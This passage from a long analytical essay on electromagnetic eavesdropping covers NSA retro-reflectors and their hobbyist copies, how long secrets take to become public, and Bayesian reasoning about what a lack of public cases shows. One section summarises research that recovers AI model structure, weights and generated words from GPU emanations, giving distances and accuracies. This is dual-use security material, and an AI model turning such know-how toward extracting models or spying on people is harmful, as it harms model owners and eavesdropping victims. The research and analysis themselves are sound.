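Hobbyists and security researchers began building devices from the catalogue within months of its publication. The best known is Michael Ossmann, who designed a software-defined radio called HackRF. *Building Retro Reflectors* (Schneier, 2014) quotes an article describing how Ossmann used HackRF to reconstruct the video and keyboard systems. After much trial and error, he found that a reflector needed little more than a tiny transistor and a two-centimetre wire as an antenna.

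A hobbyist who calls himself GBPPR2 built a version of LOUDAUTO and, according to Hackaday, planned to build RAGEMASTER next. Ossmann also started the NSA Playset, a project in which volunteers publish designs for equipment like NSA's. The designs include reflectors for USB keyboards, older PS/2 keyboards and VGA monitors. Academic engineers have since measured such attacks more carefully. Wakabayashi and colleagues, for example, read a USB keyboard from about 10 metres, about two-thirds of the 50 feet (15 metres) at which NSA could find a TAWDRYYARD.

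A working copy proves that the principle is sound and that the catalogue's price for the parts is believable. It is weaker evidence of how NSA's own device works, because the builder may have solved the same problem differently. It also adds little evidence that the device was used.

The copies are more informative about other countries' capabilities. If one engineer with a circuit board and a software-defined radio could reproduce the system in a few months, any competent intelligence service could have done so too, even without the catalogue. The copies are also useful to defenders. The reader who explained the square wave on Schneier's blog noted that a strong beam makes the transistor in a reflector give off harmonics, signals at multiples of the beam's frequency. Searchers could sweep a room with their own beam to look for these harmonics, and could use a home-made reflector to test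 how well this works.

### What leakers took and editors withheld

Leakers can take only documents they have access to. Snowden had broad access as a systems administrator, but may have downloaded files mainly from an NSA-wide network. The 2017 article suggests that he avoided the local network at his Hawaii office, perhaps because documents from it would have helped to identify him. The catalogue's source may have taken only what was available at his own workplace. Both may therefore have missed any programme that NSA restricted to a few dozen people.

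The catalogue is also biased towards implants, because ANT served hackers who broke into machines and maintained access to them. A team that collected emanations with an antenna from a rented room would have bought its receivers elsewhere, and no comparable catalogue from such a team has become public. WILL's *Report Details NSA’s Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data* quotes *Der Spiegel*'s warning that "the catalog is not up to date", and the magazine also thought it far from complete.

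Editors then chose roughly 1,200 of Snowden's documents to publish, a small fraction of what he took, and removed names, targets and sometimes techniques. Since December 2025 an anonymous collective called Libroot has been re-examining the published files for details that others missed. It found that someone had deleted passages about American intelligence sites inside the United States from two documents but left in similar passages about sites abroad.

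In January 2015 *Der Spiegel* published an interview with an NSA hacker but blanked out one section. Its journalists showed that section unredacted at a talk that July, and Libroot described the redaction in October 2026. The section seems to describe how NSA could turn a device's Wi-Fi card into a beacon. The card transmits on command, so this is not emanation collection, but the redaction shows that an editor could withhold a method from the public much as a government reviewer would.

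The documents are also dated. RAGEMASTER taps an analogue video line, and digital connections have since replaced most of those. But Granier and colleagues showed in 2026 that the principle still works, by reading a digital network cable with a retro-reflector. In *The Secrecy of the Snowden Documents*, Schneier thought it reasonable to assume that other countries had similar capabilities in 2008 and that everyone had improved in the seven years since. The hobbyists' success supports the first assumption. The second is plausible, but no leaked document shows how much any country has improved.

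As of early December 2026, no later leak or official disclosure is known to describe recent emanation collection by any state, so the public evidence on American equipment and targets still stops in 2010. In 2015 the news website *The Intercept* published a catalogue of equipment for intercepting mobile phones, but this equipment collects signals that the phones are designed to send. The software that the Shadow Brokers released and the CIA files that WikiLeaks published from March 2017 both concern hacking. None of Libroot's ten postings up to 20 November 2026 concerns emanation collection. Official releases since 2014, such as the fuller copy of Boak's lectures and the last edition of Maneki's history, are about the Cold War.

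## How far public knowledge trails secret capability

As of 2026, the latest leaked list of NSA operations is 16 years old, so anyone estimating what states can collect now has to do so indirectly. One way is to look at how long earlier secrets lasted before becoming public. Another is to look at what university researchers can do openly, since a state can presumably do at least as much.

The disclosure delay of a technique is the time between its first use or discovery and its first public description. Official confirmation usually takes longer and sometimes never comes.

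### Six secrets with dates

Three of the cases below concern collection from machines. The other three come from cryptology, the science of making and breaking ciphers, where the dates are better known. Each delay is the difference between two calendar years, and a plus sign marks a delay that continues in 2026.

| Secret | First known use or discovery | First public description | Delay | Official account | Delay |
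|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a machine's stray signals (Bell Labs) | 1943 | 1985 | 42 | 2007 | 64 |
| Microphone beside the Egyptian cipher machine (ENGULF) | 1956 | 1987 | 31 | None | 70+ |
| Public-key encryption (GCHQ) | 1970 | 1976 | 6 | 1997 | 27 |
| Ownership of Crypto AG (CIA and West Germany) | 1970 | 2020 | 50 | None from the owners | 56+ |
| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM and NSA) | 1974 | 1990 | 16 | 1994 | 20 |
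| Bugged typewriters (GUNMAN) | 1976 | 1985 | 9 | 2011 | 35 |

Most of these dates depend on which events are counted. The 42-year gap ends in 1985, when Wim van Eck made the general danger of stray signals widely known, but he worked on screens, and Bell's discovery stayed secret until 2007. Any earlier published remark about machines leaking signals would shorten the gap. The ENGULF dates depend on Peter Wright's account.

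Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate privately, because anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. James Ellis of GCHQ argued in a classified paper of 1970 that something like this was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American academics, published the idea in 1976, six years after Ellis's paper. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* dates GCHQ's work to 1973, which would make the gap three years. The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, puts Cocks four years ahead of the academics who rediscovered his method.

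GCHQ began publishing its papers on public-key cryptography online in December 1997, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The cryptographer Matt Blaze alerted a mailing list on 16 December and, in *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997), called Ellis's account "without a doubt the most interesting paper I've seen in a while".

Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking ciphers. The analyst encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies what happens to the difference. Many ciphers mix a message with the key by an operation written ⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If the same key *k* goes into two messages *a* and *b*, it cancels out:

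$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b$$

The analyst can therefore follow the difference part of the way through the cipher without knowing the key. A team at IBM understood this by 1974, when it was designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the American government's cipher for unclassified data. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the team, describes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* how the team strengthened DES against the method and, after talks with NSA, kept its reasons secret. The worry was that the United States would lose its lead over other countries if the reasons were published. Many outsiders took the silence as a sign that DES had a hidden trap door.

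Public researchers rediscovered the method in stages. Bert den Boer used some of its ideas in 1988, Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Coppersmith, a participant, published his account in IBM's own journal in 1994, but it doesn't give the date when NSA first knew. In *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, Farquhar (2008) recalls asking an Australian intelligence officer in the late 1990s what the allied agencies called the method, and the officer thought about it and declined to answer.

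The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, Boris Hagelin's Swiss cipher machine company, in 1970. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed this in February 2020, using an internal CIA history. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed it later that year, but neither agency is known to have released its own account. American reporters had already alleged in 1995 that NSA had rigged the company's machines, so an attentive reader could have learned of the rigging, the more useful half of the secret, 25 years after the purchase.

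The delays to first public description run from 6 to 50 years, with a median of 23.5. With so few cases, the median depends heavily on which ones are included and how they are dated. Adding the Great Seal bug, which the Americans showed to the United Nations 15 years after the ambassador received it, would lower the median to 16. Dating the Crypto AG disclosure to 1995 would instead lower it to 20.5.

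### Why the true delay is longer

Even if every date is right, the median is too low for techniques of this kind, because it leaves out those that are still secret. The official accounts in the table show how much this can matter. Four of the secrets have an official account, which came after 20, 27, 35 and 64 years, a median of 31. ENGULF and Crypto AG still have none after at least 70 and 56 years. Including them makes the two middle values 35 and something between 56 and 64, so the median rises by about 15 years, to between 45 and 50.

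That correction is possible only because Wright and a few journalists revealed that the two secrets existed. Nobody outside government can correct the delays to first public description in the same way, because a technique that nobody has publicly described can't be in the table.

Suppose that states develop ten techniques in some year and that the public learns of them after 4, 8, 12, 18, 25, 35, 45, 55, 70 and 90 years. The true median is 30. An observer in 2026 sees only the delays that have already ended:

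| Year of first use | Techniques public by 2026 | Median delay the observer sees | True median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 9 of 10 | 25 | 30 |
| 1990 | 6 of 10 | 15 | 30 |
| 2010 | 3 of 10 | 8 | 30 |

A technique first used in 2010 cannot yet have a recorded delay of more than 16 years between use and public disclosure. Statisticians call this limit right truncation. It creates a false trend, in which the observed median delay drops from 25 years to 8 although secrecy has not changed. Reports that secrets now come out faster than they did in the Cold War are therefore suspect unless they correct for truncation.

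The starting dates may also make the delay look shorter than it was. The KGB may have bugged typewriters before the first one that inspectors identified, and NSA may have known about differential cryptanalysis before IBM did.

An opposite bias makes the typical delay look too long, because a technique that a newspaper exposes within months seldom becomes a famous case. The table is therefore a poor guide to everything states try to hide, but it is better evidence about techniques they guard well for at least a few years. For those techniques, the typical delay is probably longer than 23.5 years, by an unknown amount.

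The delay also depends partly on how many outsiders were looking, so a long delay doesn't mean they would need that long to catch up if they tried.

### Open research as a floor

Readers can infer a minimum level of state capability from published experiments without having to trust an agency. If a university team can read a screen through three walls, so can a government that hires similar engineers and buys the same equipment. The experiments don't show how much more a state might be able to do.

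In 1985 van Eck used a television set in which hand-tuned circuits replaced the ones that hold the picture steady. He demonstrated the attack on the BBC programme *Tomorrow's World*. Kuhn (2006), in *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*, found that some flat screens, which many people had hoped would end the problem, were easier to eavesdrop on than the old tubes because the fast digital cables that feed them radiate strongly. He recovered readable text from a notebook computer 10 metres away, through three plasterboard walls. He did this without a directional antenna, in a building with well over a hundred other computers.

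Kuhn also describes reading a tube monitor from the flicker of its light on a wall, and an experiment in which other researchers recovered secret values from a server's encryption card with an antenna 5 metres away. By then, a circuit board costing a few hundred euros was replacing signal-processing equipment that had once filled a rack and been very expensive.

Kuhn's paper illustrates how little outsiders knew about the secret work. He was among the leading researchers publishing openly in the field, and he dated the start of military research to around 1960. NSA's release the following year traced it to Bell's work in 1943.

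### What leaks from AI processors

A trained AI model consists of a structure (the number, type and size of its layers) and weights. Most models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of calculations at once. The signals from these calculations mix together, which makes GPUs hard to eavesdrop on.

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) appears to be the first paper to recover weights from a GPU's stray emissions. Three papers from 2026 extend the work. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacks the specialised circuits that modern models use and also tests an antenna a metre away. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recovers the structure of models from across a room and through walls. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) recovers words that a small language model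 was producing.

| Experiment | Hardware | Distance | What the attacker needed beforehand | What came out | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Two small Nvidia Jetson boards | Probe at the chip | The model's structure, known or chosen inputs, a matching board | 9,564 weights and biases on one board, 316 weights on the other | No overall error rate |
| *Kraken*, close up | One Jetson board | Probe at the chip | The structure and chosen inputs | All 288 weights of one layer | None missed |
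| *Kraken*, at a distance | Nvidia RTX 4090 | 1 metre, through glass | Known inputs and seven of every eight neighbouring weights | Likely values for single weights | True value ranked 1st, 5th and 12th of 5,106 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Five consumer Nvidia cards | Up to 6 metres, or through a wall | No access to the target, but practice on similar cards | Model structure | 97.6% of layers and 94.0% of layer settings |
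| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | Probe under the processor | Labelled recordings from a reference device | Output words and part of the prompt | 97.2% on 50 practised words |

Structure is the easiest thing to recover from a distance. Each type of layer uses the card's memory in a different pattern, which changes the strength of radio signals that the card gives off anyway. In tests on one card, Xiao and colleagues identified about 87 per cent of layers correctly at 5 metres, but only 42 per cent at 7. A concrete wall made little difference. Practising on a card from a different generation reduced accuracy more, to an average of about 70 per cent. In a preliminary trial, a dish antenna worked from more than 10 metres.

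Recovering weights takes far more effort. The attacker guesses a weight, calculates how the chip's registers would change if the guess were right, and checks which guess best fits a very large number of recordings. For the older board, the *BarraCUDA* team spent 10 days recording and one or two more aligning the results. Calculating each weight then took about six minutes. At that rate, a million weights would take one computer more than 11 years, though many computers could share the work. Horvath and colleagues judged that they did not have the resources to extract a full model but that a well-funded company or state would.

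*Kraken* cut the number of recordings the close-up attack needs per weight from millions to a few hundred thousand or fewer by modelling a group of 32 parallel calculations instead of one, but the network it attacked had only two layers.

The result at 1 metre has attracted attention because the target was a language model on a powerful card, but the test was very favourable to the attacker. The team assumed it already knew seven weights and used 2 million recordings to look for the eighth. The three rankings are examples, and the paper gives no failure rate. They are unlikely to be luck, since a random ranking would put the true value in the top 12 only about once in 425 attempts. The experiment therefore shows that some information about weights reaches an antenna a metre away, though Horvath and colleagues call exploiting it "not yet practical".

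The language model experiment also needs careful reading. Alhalawani and colleagues tested their method on recordings from the same collection they had used for training, with the processor's speed fixed and a signal from the device marking the right moment. On words outside the training set, the true word was among the top 100 candidates in 67 per cent of cases and almost never among the top five. Still, narrowing 128,256 vocabulary entries to 100 would help an analyst who could guess at the context. They also reconstructed prompts and got the key word right 88.7 per cent of the time, but every prompt in that test followed the same short sentence pattern.

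Google's AI chips leak too. Researchers at NC State University placed a probe on top of one and worked out the structure of the model it was running. They needed access to the device while it was running and to a second one with the same specifications.

Some attacks measure power instead of radio waves, often without extra equipment. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) surveys cases in which an attacker reads a processor's built-in power meter through software. In one case, power readings from rented cloud GPUs revealed which family of models was running. Such an attacker already has some access to the machine, so the result is weak evidence of what a listener outside the building could learn. Research on AI chips pays little attention to sound, which was useful against cipher machines.

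Together, the experiments support a fairly high minimum estimate of how much of a model's structure a secret program could recover, and a low one for its weights. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a researcher at Binghamton University, writes on the blog Computer Architecture Today that no existing attack of this type can reliably recover the weights of models with billions of them. He thinks attackers will do better to collect coarse facts about the weights, such as how many are zero, and use those facts to train an imitation of the model.

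### How large is the secret lead?

The belief that intelligence agencies are decades ahead comes largely from cryptology, where people were already disputing it in the 1990s. In the mailing-list exchange *Key length security (calculations!)* (1994), one participant argued that the best academics published many papers a year and that salaried NSA mathematicians, who could not publish, were unlikely to have got much further. Another replied that a small IBM team had found differential cryptanalysis some 16 years before the academics did.

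The two are easier to reconcile given how many outsiders were working on each subject at the time. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that all American research on cryptography after the Second World War took place at NSA, until DES gave everyone else a serious cipher to study. Outsiders found public-key encryption 6 years after it was discovered in secret, and differential cryptanalysis 16 years after. Stray signals attracted much less open interest, and the delay was 42 years. Three cases can't prove a rule, but it is reasonable to expect a secret lead to shrink when a large open community starts competing.

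There is strong evidence that secret work on emanations was years ahead of public knowledge in the past. NSA ran field tests on the Flexowriter long before van Eck modified his television. Hobbyists copied NSA's retro-reflectors within months of the catalogue's leak, but by then one had been in service at NSA for more than five years. NSA's advantage here seems to have been mostly the idea and the experience of using it, since the parts were cheap and the skills were common.

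Cheap equipment such as software-defined radios has clearly put simple attacks within reach of small states and criminals. People often argue that this equipment and academic work have also closed the gap between public knowledge and secret capability, but that doesn't follow. The leading states can buy the same radios, read the same papers and add whatever they have learned in secret.

Every receiver has to contend with background noise, and good commercial amplifiers already add little of their own, so a secret receiver can't be vastly more sensitive than the best one in a university. A state can still collect from further away by using a larger antenna, combining more recordings or getting the receiver closer to the target. In open space, the power of a signal falls with the square of the distance, so it is a hundred times weaker at 60 metres than at 6. A state with enough resources could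 make up much of that difference without any secret science, although walls and interference would make it harder.

AI chips are also a newer target than office machines. Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 in 2022, so no agency can have studied it for decades, and outsiders can buy one as easily as a government can. *Kraken* improved on *BarraCUDA* in a little over two years. An agency's older knowledge of how to extract weak signals from noise would still apply, and it could have made the same improvement earlier without telling anyone.

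Open researchers are now studying active attacks as well, and publishing measurements that anyone can check. *Injected and Leaked* (2026) describes aiming a radio signal at ordinary consumer devices, including headphones and landline telephones, so that they leak more than they otherwise would. It counts an attack as working at a given distance if 5 of 30 attempts succeed, which is a generous measure of maximum range. NSA was probably writing about something similar in 1972 under the heading "Flooding". If so, secret work on this subject began at least half a century ago.

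An agency's head start may also matter less than it seems. Schneier accepts in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that British intelligence discovered the mathematics of public-key encryption first, but argues that it never understood the significance. Academics who came later built the systems the world uses.

States could fairly be described as decades ahead of public knowledge in the 1950s and 1960s, but there is no good evidence that they still are in 2026. They probably have only a small lead in knowing which common devices leak signals. Their lead in range and reliability is probably larger, because they can buy better antennas and spend more time on the work. They may be furthest ahead in operations against real targets, which universities don't carry out. In 2006 Kuhn could cite few published cases of anyone gaining a practical benefit from such signals, and one of them was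 Wright's story about the French embassy.

If NSA ever releases the text under "Seismics" and "Flooding" in Friedman's article, comparing it with what outsiders have published by then would be a modest test of the gap. An effect that no open researcher had described would be strong evidence of a lead lasting more than 50 years. Material already in the open literature would support the sceptics, but only about what NSA knew in 1972.

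## Reasoning from a record that others have filtered

The lack of public cases of emanation collection since 2010 may mean that states have largely given up the method, that they are using it undetected, or that their victims have noticed and kept quiet. To choose among these explanations, a reader has to estimate how likely it is that an operation would have become public by now.

### Four filters

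An operation normally becomes public only if somebody detects it, somebody records it, the record survives and somebody discloses it. Each of these filters has blocked or nearly blocked a real case. American inspectors X-rayed typewriters in Moscow in 1978 and missed the bugs. The antenna under the eaves of the Japanese hospital was gone by the next day, so the only evidence of it is the account of the officer who saw it. Most of the wartime files on Bell's discovery disappeared, and the CIA had to rediscover the leak in 1951. France found the bugs in its Moscow teleprinters, but the public learned of them only because a magazine obtained an embassy cable.

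Each filter acts on what the previous one let through, so the chances multiply:

$$P(\text{public}) = P(\text{detected})\times P(\text{recorded})\times P(\text{preserved})\times P(\text{disclosed})$$

Each chance after the first applies only to operations that passed the earlier stages. If two-thirds of the cases that reach each stage (recording, preservation and disclosure) pass it, about 30 per cent pass all three.

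People on the collector's side can bypass these filters, as Peter Wright and Edward Snowden did. Suppose the victim's side makes 6 in 100 operations public, and leaks or memoirs reveal 5 in 100. If the two routes are independent, about 89 in 100 stay hidden.

The chance of detection is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can count the operations that went undetected. A government could hide dummy devices in its own offices to measure how often its inspectors find them, but that would not measure their chance of finding a receiver across the street.

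Cryptome (1999), a website that publishes government documents, also reported the 1998 request for 22 TEMPEST documents, which gives a little evidence on disclosure. NSA at first released 9 per cent of them at least in part, and 45 per cent after a single appeal. Most were papers about protection, and the requester already knew they existed, so NSA probably releases reports on actual operations much less often.

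Filters also change which kinds of operation the public hears about. In an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington, someone who fishes with a wide-mesh net and looks only at the catch may conclude that the lake has no small fish. Philosophers of science call this an observation selection effect, and Sober uses fishing as one of his examples. Similarly, searches of buildings find implants, so implants are overrepresented in the public record.

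### How much silence should change a belief

The astronomer Carl Sagan called it a fallacy to argue that something must be true because nobody has proved it false, or the reverse. The philosopher Christopher Stephens agrees but points out that Sagan was objecting to a claim of certainty. Whether a lack of evidence can make something less probable is a different question.

An observer can answer that question with Bayes' rule. Suppose there are 1,000 states that look alike from outside, and 300 of them run an emanation operation against a certain embassy. Before learning anything more, the observer should give any one of these states a 0.30 chance of running one. This starting belief is called the prior.

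Now suppose that the embassy has a 0.2 chance of detecting an operation, and that a detected operation has a 0.3 chance of being recorded, preserved and disclosed. The chance that an operation becomes public is then 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06, so 18 of the 300 active states are exposed and 282 are not. The 700 inactive states also produce no public case, assuming for now that nobody invents one. That makes 982 states with no public case, of which 282 are active. An observer who hears nothing therefore lowers their belief that the state is active only from 0.30 to about 0.29.

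In symbols, with *H* for the hypothesis that the state is active and *S* for silence:

$$P(H\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(S\mid H)\,P(H)+P(S\mid \text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)}=\frac{0.94\times0.30}{0.94\times0.30+1\times0.70}\approx0.29$$

If the chance of detection is 0.8 and the chance of disclosure is 0.9, then 216 of the 300 active states are exposed and 84 are not. There are now 784 silent states, and the belief falls to 84/784, or about 0.11.

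Silence counts against a hypothesis whenever it is less likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. How much it counts depends on the size of the difference. According to an essay on Read the Sequences, a website on reasoning, when a cause seldom leaves signs, their absence is very weak evidence against it, but still evidence. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, similarly consider the textbook examples of this supposed fallacy weak rather than unsound.

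Disclosures can also take decades. If the embassy has a 0.8 chance of detecting an operation, but only one detected case in ten becomes public within five years, five years of silence lowers the belief from 0.30 to only 0.28. The lack of public cases from the 2020s is therefore very weak evidence that states have stopped.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, doubts that such calculations capture how scientists use missing evidence. He argues from a case in palaeogeology that researchers appeal to absent evidence even when they had little reason to expect any. He considers this justified because it gives them a scaffold for investigating related assumptions. The small number of Chinese operations on record should likewise prompt questions about who has searched the embassies in Beijing and whether their governments publish what they find. But the answers mainly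 improve estimates of detection and disclosure, and a reader still needs something like Bayes' rule to turn those estimates into a belief.

### Silence about twenty operations

A state that collects emanations would probably do it more than once. Suppose that an active state ran 20 operations, each with the weak chances of 0.2 for detection and 0.3 for disclosure. If the operations are independent, the chance that all of them stay hidden is

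$$0.94^{20}\approx0.29$$

Silence then lowers the belief from 0.30 to about 0.11, as much as silence about one operation with excellent chances of detection and disclosure would. Outsiders therefore seem able to learn from silence even when detectors are poor and governments are secretive, since even a low chance of exposure adds up over enough operations.

The calculation fails if the operations share a filter. The Secular Frontier's *The Argument from Silence, Part 2* (2012), which deals with what early sources leave out about the empty tomb of Jesus, sets out the general rule for three silent sources:

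$$P(S_1,S_2,S_3\mid H)=P(S_1\mid H)\times P(S_2\mid S_1,H)\times P(S_3\mid S_1,S_2,H)$$

A reader has to judge the second source's silence in light of the first's. If both sources have the same reason to keep quiet, the first silence makes the second more likely, so the second adds less evidence.

For emanations, one office may decide whether any of the 20 cases becomes public. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that its policy is to publish every case its inspectors detect, and a 0.7 chance that its policy is to publish none. With 20 operations, the inspectors will almost certainly detect at least one, but the chance that nothing is published is still about 0.70. The absence of published cases therefore lowers the belief only to 0.23.

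Detection can also fail for all the operations at once. If the collectors use a method that none of the victim's equipment can register, the inspectors will miss the twentieth operation for the same reason they missed the first. If there is a 0.2 chance that the equipment detects every operation and a 0.8 chance that it detects none, and a single office controls disclosure, 20 operations provide no more evidence than one.

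| Assumption about an active state | Chance of silence | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|
| One operation, detection 0.2, disclosure 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| One operation, detection 0.8, disclosure 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| One recent operation, detection 0.8, disclosure so far 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Twenty independent operations, 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Twenty operations, one office controls disclosure | 0.70 | 0.23 |
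| Twenty operations, shared detectors and one office | 0.94 | 0.29 |

Real cases probably fall between full independence and full dependence. Several governments guard embassies, and France and the United States found Soviet bugs separately. But allies share detectors and training, and they protect each other's secrets. Twenty operations against 20 countries unfriendly to each other would therefore provide better evidence than 20 against members of one alliance.

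### Ten accounts of one witness

Positive reports raise the same problem. Suppose a former officer describes an operation, and he is three times as likely to tell the story if it is true as if it is false. His account raises the probability that the operation took place from 0.30 to 0.56. Ten independent witnesses of the same quality would raise it from 0.30 to above 0.9999.

If the other nine accounts merely copy his, the belief stays at 0.56, because those writers would have repeated the story whether or not it was true. If each of the nine instead had an independent 5 per cent chance of catching and dropping a false story, seeing all nine repeat it would raise the belief to about 0.67. Most general accounts of ENGULF and STOCKADE depend on Wright in this way, so a reader should count sources with separate access to the events and ignore how many books mention the operations.

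A repeated account can have some value as evidence if the person repeating it has independent knowledge of the subject. If a retired GCHQ analyst repeated Wright's story with approval, that would add evidence even without a new fact, because he would have been in a position to dispute it.

The calculations so far assume that people report honestly or not at all. But a government might announce a find it never made, or a hostile service might plant a story with several journalists so that it seems to have several sources. In the earlier example of 1,000 states, 300 are active, and 18 of those are true public cases. If 2 per cent of the 700 inactive states are falsely accused, that adds 14 false cases, and a public case raises the belief that a state is active from 0.30 to only 0.56. If 6 per cent are falsely accused, there are 42 false cases, and the belief stays at 0.30.

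Intelligence services also try to avoid detection. The KGB designed the typewriter bugs to escape American detectors and could switch them off during inspections. Inspectors who catch 80 per cent of dummy devices may catch a much smaller share of an opponent's, because the opponent chooses its methods with the inspectors' equipment in mind. A victim who finds a device may also leave it in place to feed the listeners false information, which delays disclosure.

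### "No public case, so no threat"

A lack of public reports of emanation collection against a certain kind of target shows that nobody is doing it only if such collection would very likely be detected and disclosed. People who argue from the lack of reports rely on this unstated assumption and rarely show that it is true.

A careful version appears in the Joint Security Commission's *Redefining Security* (1994), a report to the US Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence. Considering only sites inside the United States, the commission concluded in the chapter *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security* that the TEMPEST threat was minimal, and it recommended countermeasures only in response to specific threat data. It reasoned that emanation collection takes expertise, closeness to the target and a lot of time, and that a foreign government would be unlikely to risk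 this in an environment it did not control.

The public record gives this reasoning some support. The Soviet operations in Moscow, the British ones that Wright describes in London and the American ones against the EU delegation in Washington all took place on the collector's own territory, where the host can rent the flat across the street, control the customs office and send in the telephone engineers without much fear of arrest. The commission could also draw on a classified study of 40 years of domestic inspections, which had uncovered few bugs. A lack of finds in classified files is stronger evidence than a lack of finds in the public record, because finds may have been kept secret from the public.

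But inspections for bugs are poor evidence about passive interception, which leaves nothing in the building to find. The study also noted that inspectors found few devices in places with good physical security, which could mean that nobody tried to plant them there or that the precautions worked. Some agencies kept their domestic TEMPEST measures because they believed the measures discouraged attempts. If they were right, the lack of attacks was partly due to the protection and could not show that the protection was unnecessary.

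The chapter first calls the threat "minimal", which the commission's evidence supports. Two paragraphs later, it refers to "the absence of a domestic threat", a stronger claim that the evidence does not support.

The lack of finds also affected later searches. The Joint Security Commission reported that the failure to find bugs at home, together with budget pressure, had led to cuts at the training academy for search teams and at two technical laboratories. It wanted the training and laboratory work to continue but recommended ending routine domestic searches. Joint Security Commission II later recorded that a policy President Bill Clinton approved in September 1997 made searches depend on a known threat. Fewer searches make detection less likely. Suppose a detected case has a 0.9 chance of becoming known. If the chance of detection is 0.8, silence lowers a prior of 0.30 to 0.11, but if the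 chance of detection is 0.2, silence lowers it only to 0.26. The lack of domestic finds since the 1990s is therefore weaker evidence of absence than it would be if routine searches had continued.

Modern defenders of the argument can point to easier methods of collection. In a January 2026 memorandum published by Senator Wyden's office (2026), analysts at the Congressional Research Service wrote that ordinary cyberattacks give direct access to data and make indirect collection unnecessary "except in the most unique circumstances". This is a good reason to start with a low prior for most targets, and it doesn't depend on the lack of known cases. The reason is weaker for computers with no outside connection. The analysts also noted that passive collection may appeal to a foreign service because it avoids the risk of discovery, so the lack of known cases is least informative about the method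 a cautious service would prefer.

### "It is secret, so they can do anything"

People who make the opposite error also start from a true premise, that governments keep most of their work on emanations secret. They then assume that governments would hide only something powerful, and conclude that outsiders cannot rely on any limit to what governments can do.

The assumption is false, because governments also withhold failures, allies' routine notes and employees' names. Even if it were true, the conclusion would not follow. A secret receiver still has limits, even if they are unknown, because it is subject to the same background noise and the same weakening of signals over distance as a university's.

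In December 1976 a group of outside experts known as Team B fell into a similar error about Soviet anti-submarine warfare. The Director of Central Intelligence had asked them to challenge the official estimates of Soviet strategy. Their report, which the CIA has released with deletions, argued in these steps:

1. Finding American missile submarines was among the Soviet Union's highest defensive priorities.
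2. The Soviets had spent heavily for a decade on ways of doing so without relying on sound, such as detecting a submarine's wake or magnetic field.
3. American specialists did not fully understand the technologies.
4. American intelligence had not seen a deployed system, which Team B found "difficult to understand".
5. The Soviets might therefore have deployed some systems already.

The first three steps are reasons to take the programme seriously. The problem is using the fourth to support the fifth. If American intelligence had just a 50% chance of spotting a deployed system, failing to see one should have lowered a prior of 0.30 to about 0.18. Team B instead treated that failure as a hint that a system had been deployed. It also overlooked the simple explanation that the Soviets had tried hard and not yet succeeded.

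Silence can support a hypothesis, but only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and inferred that the work had become secret. Physicists with nothing to hide would have kept publishing, so their sudden silence was good evidence. Nothing comparable happened with emanations, because intelligence agencies worked on them in secret from the start. A closer parallel would be a university group that stopped publishing on signals from AI chips after taking government money.

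The official estimate gave the Soviets little potential for success in the next ten years, although its drafters admitted that they lacked information about the research. Team B's best point was the more modest one that the probabilities were "not zero", and it asked for a review by neutral scientists. That was a fair response to an overconfident forecast. The GeoGarage (2017) blog describes a wake detector called SOKS that the Soviets fitted to attack submarines, so they did field some equipment of the kind Team B had in mind, but this does not show that they could track the American fleet across an open ocean.

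Opinions of the Team B exercise still differ. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) presents Team B as a needed correction to analysts who relied on technical data and assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, an internal CIA comment, called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but accepted that the agency had put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives.

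The same modest version is defensible for emanations. Secret work was decades ahead of public knowledge in the past, and open experiments show only the minimum a state can do. An outsider should therefore allow for a range of capabilities above that minimum, with the most extreme ones least likely. This is different from assuming that a state can read any machine at any distance. In a March 2026 letter accompanying the memorandum from Wyden's office, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown called emanation collection a "serious national security threat" and asked government auditors to find out its scale. The request is sensible, but until someone answers it, "serious" goes beyond the evidence attached to the letter. The Congressional Research Service analysts were more cautious, noting that little has been established about how much skill an attacker needs or how well laboratory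 results carry over to real targets.

### Likelihood and confidence

When stating their conclusions, American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The directive distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which people conflate in everyday speech. Likelihood is the chance that an event has happened or will happen. Confidence describes how good a basis the analyst has for that judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the subject.

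For likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
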